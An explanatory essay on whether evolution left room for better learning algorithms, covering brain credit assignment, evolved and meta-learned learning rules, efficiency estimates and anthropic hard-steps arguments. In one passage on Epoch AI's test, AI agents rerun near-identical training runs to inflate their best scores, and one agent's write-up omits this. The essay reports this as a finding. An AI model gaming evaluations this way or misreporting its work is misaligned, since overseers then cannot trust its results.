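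Separate synapses also cannot share one weight. To recognise an edge anywhere in a picture, an engineer's network can use one set of 25 connection strengths at 1,000 positions, and every position helps to improve that set. A brain needs 1,000 separate sets, or 25,000 synapses, and an edge in one place does not train the synapses for other places. Eye movements may provide part of the same benefit, and sleep might provide more. In 2021 Roman Pogodin and colleagues simulated networks that paused occasionally to give neurons for different positions the same input, so that their synapses could become alike. These networks recognised pictures nearly as well as networks with shared weights.

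Finally, a brain cannot copy its learned connections into another brain. No two brains have the same neurons and wiring, so a list of one person's synapse strengths would be useless in anyone else's head. But a thousand copies of an AI model can each learn from different material and then average their changes. This gives the model far more experience to learn from, though it doesn't change how much a single learner gets from a single experience.

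### Whether the cortex approximates backpropagation

Lillicrap's team included Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to popularise backpropagation in the 1980s. They argue that the brain could get much the same result through the many connections that run from later areas of the cortex back to earlier ones. Feedback would move the output slightly towards the right answer, and the backward connections would pass this change on to the hidden neurons. In the example, if feedback raises the output from 0 to 0.1, backward connections of 2 and −1 change the hidden neurons by +0.2 and −0.1. Each earlier synapse then changes by its input multiplied by the change in the neuron it feeds, both of which are available at the synapse. With an input of 1, the synapses change by +0.2 and −0.1, the same changes as in backpropagation.

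For this to work exactly, the backward connections must match the forward ones. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) explain how a match could develop in a related kind of network. If learning changes both connections by the same amount and old strengths gradually fade, the initial mismatch fades too. A rough match may be enough for simple tasks. In 2016 Lillicrap and colleagues showed that small networks can learn even with random backward connections, because the forward connections gradually line up with them. But in 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that learning with random backward connections did far worse than backpropagation on a large image-recognition test.

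These results suggest that selection could have approached backpropagation in small steps. Crude feedback already helps an animal learn, and better-matched feedback helps more, so there may be no deep fitness valley along the way. Synced (2020) quotes Lillicrap and colleagues as concluding similarly that slow evolution would probably favour brains that come as close as possible to calculating how each synapse should change. Experiments on real brains have only begun to test this prediction.

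The most direct test so far appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. According to MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues linked eight to ten neurons in a mouse's brain to a visual display. The mouse earned a sugary reward when one group of these neurons became more active and the other less active. *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* (Francioni, Tang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, notes that the two groups were intermingled, so a signal that simply spread through the area could not have been specific to either one. The mice learned the task within a week. As they learned, the two groups received opposite signals at their dendrites, the branches through which neurons receive input. When the researchers suppressed these signals, the mice failed to learn.

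This is good evidence that the cortex doesn't depend only on broadcast signals such as dopamine. But the chosen neurons controlled the display directly, so the experiment doesn't show whether equally precise signals reach neurons many steps from the result, where credit assignment is hardest.

Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, simulate one way for such signals to cross many areas. Each area of their model has some neurons that represent what the network perceives or predicts and others that represent errors. They based the connections between areas on the macaque visual cortex. Activity and errors flow at the same time, whereas backpropagation on a computer first runs the network forwards and then passes errors backwards. The model approximates backpropagation and learned about as well as ordinary artificial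 networks, while the rival models they tested did not scale beyond two areas. The simulation can show only that neurons might work this way, and it assumes that a neuron adds up its two kinds of input with little distortion, which may not hold for real neurons with long dendrites.

### Whether backpropagation is the better rule

By 2023 Hinton had begun to suspect that backpropagation is better than whatever the brain does. He pointed out that large language models had at most about a trillion connections, compared with the brain's 100 trillion, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He suggested that GPT-4 might have a much better learning algorithm than the brain.

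That comparison measures how much knowledge a rule can fit into a given number of connections, but brains have many connections relative to their experience. A person who lives to 80 has about 40,000 synapses for each second of life. The largest Llama 3 model, by contrast, had fewer than 40 tokens of training text for each connection. A good rule for a brain would learn as much as possible from each experience, even if it wasted synapses. GPT-4 is therefore evidence that backpropagation stores knowledge compactly, but not that it would learn more than a brain from the same few experiences.

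Song and colleagues found that a brain-like rule can do better than backpropagation when experience is limited. In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Suppose a single hidden neuron links the sight to both expectations, and all activities and connection strengths start at 1. Backpropagation weakens both the connection from the hidden neuron to the sound and the connection from the sight to the hidden neuron, which the smell also depends on. A step that lowers the expected sound from 1 to about 0.65 therefore lowers the expected smell to 0.8, although the bear was right about the smell.

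Under the other rule, which Song's team calls prospective configuration, the neurons' activity changes before the synapses do. The network holds the actual sound (0) and smell (1) fixed while the hidden neuron's activity settles. In this example, the river pulls that activity towards 1, the silence towards 0 and the smell towards 1, so it settles at their average, two-thirds. The synapses then change to make this pattern easier to produce next time. The connection to the smell strengthens, which largely makes up for the hidden neuron's weaker activity. A step that lowers the expected sound to about 0.65 now leaves the expected smell at 0.93. Each synaptic change depends only on neighbouring neurons, so real synapses might be able to make it.

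In simulations, networks trained with this rule learned faster than networks trained with backpropagation when both updated after every example, as animals must, instead of averaging over a batch. They also learned more from small amounts of data, forgot less of one task while learning another, and adapted better when the right answers changed. Song's team chose the best learning rate for each rule separately, so the comparison was reasonably fair. But the tasks were small, such as classifying tiny pictures of clothes, and the advantage may not carry over to large models. Letting the neurons settle also takes a lot of computation, though Song and colleagues cite a later variant that is about as fast as backpropagation.

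Having only local signals may therefore be less of a handicap for the brain than it seems. Brains also lack weight sharing and a long record of past activity, and these are better reasons to think that machines can learn in ways brains cannot. The same experiments suggest that backpropagation could also be improved, at least for a learner that gets few examples, one at a time.

### Evolving a learning algorithm from an empty program

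In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested whether blind variation and selection on a computer could find a learning algorithm. Each member of their population is a short program with three parts. One part sets up the memory, another makes a prediction about an example, and the third, the learning rule, changes the memory after the program receives the right answer.

All the programs start out empty. In each cycle, the search picks ten programs at random, copies the one with the best score, and replaces the oldest program in the population with the copy. Nine times out of ten, it also changes the copy at random by adding or removing an instruction, replacing a whole part with random instructions, or changing what an instruction works on. A program's score depends on how well it predicts new examples after learning from others. As in natural selection, the search has no information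 about which instruction was responsible for a good or bad score.

Good programs are extremely rare. Only about one random program in 10 million beat a standard method at fitting a simple linear relationship, even when programs could use only the necessary operations. For some other easy tasks, the rate can be one in a trillion. Random search found nothing on harder tasks, but evolutionary search could build on partial successes.

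Real's team then used data produced by small neural networks. When the programs had to imitate only one network, the evolutionary search wrote that network's connection strengths directly into the program, but with many networks to imitate, up to 100, it produced a program that learned the strengths by backpropagation. Selection on animals likewise favours learning only where conditions vary.

The team made this easier by limiting the search to operations that such networks use and by fixing the length of the programs. In a freer search, programs could use 58 operations to predict and learn, and had to tell apart two kinds of picture. The search ran for five days on 10,000 processor cores, each able to test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, so it could have tested between 9 and 43 trillion programs. The best program classified 84.1% of new pictures correctly, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed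 network with two layers of connections. Its improvements included adding noise to the input and combining connection strengths from different stages of training, both of which people had already thought of.

Evolutionary search was also good at adjusting an existing algorithm. When the team started with backpropagation and allowed little training time, all 30 searches produced a learning rate that shrank during training. With ten times as much training, only 3 of 30 did.

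Steven Byrnes objects that such searches start from building blocks that people chose. A single instruction in Real's search can multiply a table of connection strengths by a list of activities, which is what an entire layer of neurons does. People also decided that a program should have separate parts for predicting and learning. Real and colleagues acknowledge that some human bias remains. For instance, their programs receive one example at a time, so the search could not easily find methods that work on batches.

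The building blocks also remove the main difficulty that cells face. Any instruction can use any part of the memory, so in the evolved version of backpropagation a single instruction multiplies the errors by the output connections. A synapse has no such access to those connections. Even a blind search can find backpropagation when the right parts are available, but building anything similar out of cells may have been much harder for evolution. The small gain over the hand-designed network is also weak evidence that few better algorithms exist, because the search could not represent convolution, a form of weight sharing that people were already using to recognise pictures much more accurately.

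### A machine-made rule that beat human designs

Reinforcement learning is learning from rewards, such as points in a game. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel et al., 2020) described it as an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to the field's basic ideas, such as predicting future reward. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar et al., 2025) presented a machine-made learning rule that beat the best human-designed ones on a standard set of Atari video games.

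Their system has an inner and an outer level. At the inner level, many AI players learn different games. Each player's network chooses actions and makes predictions, some of which have no meaning assigned in advance. A second network receives a record of the player's actions, predictions and rewards, and sets targets for what the player should do and predict next time. The player then adjusts its connections to get closer to those targets. This second network is the learning rule, and all the players share it.

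At the outer level, the system lets the players learn for a while, then calculates how to change each connection in the second network so that the players earn more reward, and makes those changes. Repeating this many times produced the final rule. Some of the predictions without assigned meanings came to indicate upcoming large rewards and the uncertainty of the player's later choices.

The search took about 600 million steps of play in each of 57 games, or 34 billion in total, only about as much as three ordinary experiments on the same games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), the rule scored 13.86 on a summary measure of performance in these games, on which random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. It also worked on sets of games that the search had not used. A second search with 103 games and other environments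 produced a better rule.

This search was a much stronger optimizer than natural selection. Its outer level used backpropagation to calculate how every part of the rule should change, whereas Real's search only received a score for each program. Byrnes's objection applies here too, because people supplied the players' networks and the method for adjusting the networks' connections. The search improved the players' learning targets, but backpropagation still handled credit assignment within their networks.

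The result still shows that researchers had missed a better rule after decades of work, and that a direct search could find one with a moderate amount of computation. Natural selection could easily have missed better rules too. But human-designed rules may have been fairly easy to beat. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that researchers often adapted them from other kinds of machine learning, although they were not ideal for learning from rewards. A high score in video games also doesn't measure how much better a learning rule could be than the brain's.

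### How hard the next improvement is to find

People also continue to find better rules. In October 2024, Keller Jordan's Muon, a way of turning the results of backpropagation into changes in connection strengths, cut the training time of a small language model from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes.

A more recent example concerns credit assignment. Language models often learn to write computer programs by making many attempts, each marked only as a success or failure. This mark carries at most one bit, while an attempt may be 1,000 tokens long, so it doesn't show which tokens caused a failure. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a method, *Self-Distillation Policy Optimization* (SDPO), that also uses feedback such as error messages. The model re-evaluates its attempt with the feedback added to its input. Training then moves the model's original prediction for each token towards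 its prediction with the feedback.

The research group Epoch AI used SDPO to test whether AI agents could make a comparable discovery. It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Sol's method at first seemed to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the methods after similar running times. Sol also seems to have copied older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

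Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would raise their best scores. Sol's write-up omitted this, and Fable 5's mentioned it only in passing. Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training still failed to match its results, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* likewise concludes from two case studies that agents cannot yet do such research, although they make progress on narrower tasks where success is easy to check.

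Epoch's test covers only one discovery, and a successful one. Many human researchers try ideas that fail, and a typical team with the same 3,000 hours might also have failed to match SDPO. The test is therefore weak evidence that people are better than AI at finding learning rules. It is stronger evidence that a substantial improvement can be close to current methods and still hard to find, even for an optimizer that can read, plan and reason about why an experiment failed.

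The time or computation needed for each test may explain much of the difference between these searches. Real's system could test a program in less than a thousandth of a second, and Oh's could calculate which way to change its rule. Epoch's agents had to train a language model to find out whether an idea worked, so they could try relatively few ideas. In natural selection, each test took a lifetime, though a huge number ran in parallel.

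## From a weak optimizer to an estimate of room for improvement

The argument from evolution to better learning algorithms usually takes a sentence or two, but it contains four claims: evolution is a weak optimizer; the brain's learning rule is therefore far from the best possible on the measure that matters; researchers or AI systems can therefore find a better one; and the improvement will be large. Each of the first three can be true while the next is false.

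### Why a weak search can still do well

A weak optimizer can solve an easy problem perfectly. Suppose there are 100 switches, each with a right and a wrong position, and a search flips one at random and keeps the change only if the score improves. If the score is the number of right switches, the search finds the best of about 10³⁰ settings after about 450 flips. An engineer who tested each switch once would need only 100 flips but would end up with the same settings. If the score instead stays at zero until all 100 switches are right, the search will almost certainly never succeed. The search is equally weak in both cases, so an optimizer's weakness alone is a poor guide to how good its result will be.

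Evolution has solved some problems about as well as physics allows. The rods in the human eye, which handle dim light, can respond to a single photon, the smallest possible amount of light. Tuning an existing learning rule is probably more like the score that counts correct switches, while building one from interdependent new parts is more like the all-or-nothing score.

Even if a much better rule exists, it may be hard to find. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* repeats a remark by the biologist Cynthia Kenyon that an hour of a graduate student's work can achieve what a billion years of evolution could not. But the essay also notes that nobody can build a self-replicating system the size of a butterfly. Engineers' lead over evolution depends on the problem. Epoch's agents failed to match an improvement that human researchers had already found.

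The improvement may also be small. In the earlier example of the drift barrier, selection missed hundreds of slightly better alleles that together would have sped up learning by only 5% to 9%. The value of a large improvement also depends on the task. A learning rule that needed a tenth as many examples would be a huge help in robotics, where examples are scarce, but less of a help in chess, where a program can play more games to get more examples.

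### Where evolution should be easiest to beat

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth tried to identify specific ways a designer could beat evolution. He was debating Jacob Cannell in the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency*, a post that offered the money for a careful check of Cannell's claims about how close the brain is to physical limits. Wentworth was willing to accept that the brain is efficient under the constraints it evolved with. But he argued that AI could do far better if even one of those constraints severely limits brains and hardly affects machines. Cannell answered that some limits apply to machines too. For instance, a smaller three-dimensional computer has less surface through which to lose heat.

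Wentworth's first suggestion for beating evolution was to improve whatever it has had little time to refine, such as Broca's area, which helps to produce speech. A designer can also change a whole system at once, and so reach a design very different from the current one. Machines are not bound by constraints such as the size of the birth canal, scarce energy and the need to make everything out of cells.

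Finally, the environment has changed. Wentworth argued that ancestral conditions mostly changed slowly, so selection may not have strongly favoured general abilities. He mentioned the *Sphex* wasp, which leaves her prey at the entrance to her burrow while she checks inside. If someone moves the prey a few centimetres, she may drag it back and check the burrow again, many times.

Cannell disagreed most with the claim that evolution had too little time to refine the human brain. He argued that it is a standard primate brain scaled up, and that evolution mainly adjusted its size and the length of childhood. He attributed the difference between humans and other primates to language, so he thought the brain contains little that is too new for selection to have refined. He agreed that technology escapes some of biology's constraints, since cells have to copy themselves using common local materials,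 while a chip factory can use rare elements and a worldwide supply chain. But he thought the main benefit was high energy density, which is useful for engines and fast processors.

The neuron counts support Cannell's reply about time. But if the learning rule is old and selection has already tuned it well, large gains have to come from a redesign or from escaping a constraint. Wentworth also expected most of the gains to come from different constraints and a different environment. However, some of his examples, such as faster communication between AI systems and copying what one of them has learned, have little to do with the learning rule.

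Another participant said that a needlessly large brain would have been evidence that evolution had missed gains elsewhere too. By the same reasoning, an efficient brain is some evidence that evolution missed little. But selection can save energy in small steps, so the brain's efficiency is weak evidence about whether evolution missed gains that require a redesign.

### Four to fourteen orders of magnitude

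In an August 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimate the room for improvement. They list seven ways an AI could learn more efficiently than a person.

| Source of improvement | Estimated gain | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More data for a network of the brain's size | 10 to 100,000 times | 1 to 5 |
| More relevant data | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times | 0.5 to 2.5 |
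| Escaping the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times | 0.5 to 2 |
| Combining the best human genetic variants | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |
| Fundamental improvements to the learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Better coordination | 3 to 10 times | 0.5 to 1 |

These add up to between 4 and 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden thought that 14 seemed extremely high and that they might have counted some gains twice, so they lowered the upper limit to 10. In reply to a reader, Davidson reran the model with an upper limit of 16 OOMs. The chance of ten years of AI progress within one year rose from about 15% to about 25%, while the chance of three years' progress hardly changed.

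Only the fundamental improvements depend directly on evolution being a blind search. Multiplying them by the gains from escaping physical constraints gives a factor of 9 to 3,000, or about 1 to 3.5 OOMs. Multiplying the three gains from data gives a factor of 90 to 300,000,000, or about 2 to 8.5 OOMs. At the middle of each range, data accounts for more than half of the total OOMs. Most of the estimated room for improvement could therefore exist even if selection had found the best possible learning rule.

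The largest range, for the amount of data, is based on a calculation that uses the Chinchilla scaling law. According to this law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, a language model makes the best use of a given amount of computation if it trains on about 20 tokens per connection. Davidson and Houlden assume that a person has 100 trillion synapses and takes in one data point per second for 30 years, about a billion in total. That is one data point for every 100,000 synapses. If the same law applied to brains, a smaller network with more data could match the brain's performance with about 30,000 times less computation.

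But the law gives an absurd answer here. By Hoffmann's formula, the smaller network would have only about 250 million connections and train on about 8 billion tokens. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had six times as many connections and fell far short of human ability. So either the law does not apply to brains, or people take in far more than one data point per second. If one per second is about right, people learn much more from each data point than the law predicts, which suggests that the brain's learning rule is good. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the best balance for a brain could be completely different. They still find it very plausible that brains get too little data, because no animal can learn for thousands of years.

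Cannell uses the same law to argue that the human brain is already too big for the data it gets in a lifetime. This fits Davidson and Houlden's view, since both imply that a person would gain more from extra experience than from extra neurons. A participant in the debate with Wentworth doubted that anyone could convert neurons into connections, and lifetimes into training data, to within a factor of ten.

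The other two data ranges are closer to guesses. For relevance, Davidson and Houlden note that a machine learning expert spends at most eight hours a day on focused, relevant learning. But they count the rest of life as irrelevant to research, including the childhood in which the expert learned to talk and reason. For quality, they point out that people learn much faster from an outstanding teacher, and suppose that AI could produce even better material, including demonstrations of superhuman work.

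The range for physical constraints is supported by good reasons, such as the brain's slow signals and lack of weight sharing, but not by measurement. Davidson and Houlden concede that brains have an advantage from having evolved their hardware and software together. That advantage could cancel much of the benefit of escaping the brain's physical constraints, yet the range starts at a threefold gain.

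For fundamental improvements, they cite the giraffe's nerve as evidence that blind search misses good designs. They also argue that an AI could write a learning algorithm too complicated to fit in the genome's billion bits, or write knowledge directly into a system instead of having the system learn it. The size of the genome is probably not much of a limit, since backpropagation takes only a few lines of code. A system with built-in knowledge has less to learn, which is different from learning better. The fruit flies that Mery and Kawecki bred for learning needed a third to a fifth as much training. That gain is near the bottom of this range, but it came from existing alleles and not from a new learning rule.

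The estimated gain from genetic variation rests on the assumption that combining the best human variants, and making more changes of the same kind, could raise intelligence by more than 100 IQ points. Nobody has tested whether the effects would keep adding up that far beyond the normal range. The gain from coordination comes from AI systems exchanging their internal activity directly instead of using language. That would make a group more capable without improving how any member learns.

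Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their estimates are uncertain. They say that the true gains from escaping physical constraints and from fundamental improvements could exceed the top of their ranges. They also give a reason to doubt such large gains. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2 improved a hundredfold in three years, but found no examples of much larger gains. That comparison is not quite fair, because Epoch measured how much less computation it takes to reach a fixed level of ability, while Davidson and Houlden's total concerns how much more ability the same computation could produce, which may have more room to grow.

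### What our own existence can tell us

Our existence alone cannot show that evolution's search was powerful, because of what Shulman and Bostrom describe as an observation selection effect. Small improvements might lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, so that it evolves on most planets with life. Or workable algorithms might be so rare that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, everyone who asks how powerful the search was lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

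Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use. Observers could easily live on a planet where sonar never evolved. If one theory implies that sonar evolves on 1% of planets with civilizations and another implies 90%, finding it on Earth favours the second theory by 90 to 1. Finding intelligence on Earth doesn't favour one theory of how often it evolves over another, because every planet with a civilization has it.

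This reasoning treats us as a random sample of observers, a principle called the Self-Sampling Assumption. Some philosophers add the Self-Indication Assumption, which also favours theories on which more observers like us exist. That would make it overwhelmingly more likely that intelligence evolves easily, even before considering any fossil evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that people may object to drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence, and whether to add the second assumption remains disputed.

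*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* describes evolution as a search running on many planets, only a few of which produce general intelligence. If so, Earth's history shows only a small part of the search. If Earth were the one success among 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets, that would amount to about 3,300 bits of luck, enough to specify about 1,660 letters of DNA. A weak search with that much luck could find something it would normally miss. But the selection effect guarantees only a brain that can ask where it came from, so it gives no reason to expect the best possible learning rule.

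Convergent evolution partly answers the problem, because observers could exist on a planet without clever crows and octopuses. These animals evolved their intelligence separately from us, so getting that far from a simple nervous system probably did not take extraordinary luck. But they inherited neurons from an ancestor they share with us, and Shulman suggests that those early neurons may have been unusually easy to build on. No distant lineage has reached human-level intelligence either, perhaps because humans reached it first and took over the niche, or because the algorithms in crow and octopus brains do not scale up as well.

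The timing of evolution provides more evidence. The physicist Brandon Carter (1983) observed that the time humans took to evolve is within a factor of a few of the total time the Earth stays habitable. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to live on a younger planet. Carter concluded that the evolution of intelligence depends on one or two "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable.

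Robin Hanson compares such steps to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour, where we hear only about the successes. In those successes, a lock that normally takes 100 hours and one that normally takes a million years both take about a quarter of an hour. Timing can therefore suggest how many hard steps there were, but not how hard each one was.

If there are n hard steps in a habitable period T, the last one happens on average at

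nT / (n + 1).

Humans appeared about 80% of the way through the Earth's habitable period, which fits four hard steps best. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, adds to the model the long delays that followed some steps, such as the buildup of oxygen after photosynthesis began producing it. If these delays total 1.5 billion years, two or three steps fit best, and Watson counts the emergence of humans as one of them.

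Researchers disagree about whether there were any hard steps. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) concludes that the main transitions would normally take longer than the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) treats our late arrival as only weak evidence that life rarely develops intelligence.

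*A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2025) proposes that humans evolved late because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become suitable. It also argues that a step can look unique because other lineages that took it have died out. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures about 100 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants acquired theirs. Only three such species are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know they had existed. Human-like intelligence may also have evolved several times among our relatives before one species displaced the rest. The paper presents this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and does not claim to have refuted it.

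Shulman and Bostrom calculate that, even if the model is right, there was very probably at most one hard step in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. The human brain is therefore unlikely to have evolved through a long series of lucky redesigns. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) identifies symbolic language as a bottleneck, and if that was the hard step, it need not have involved a new learning rule. If luck did produce an unusually good learning rule, it may well have done so in early animals, in which case crows and octopuses could have inherited it too.
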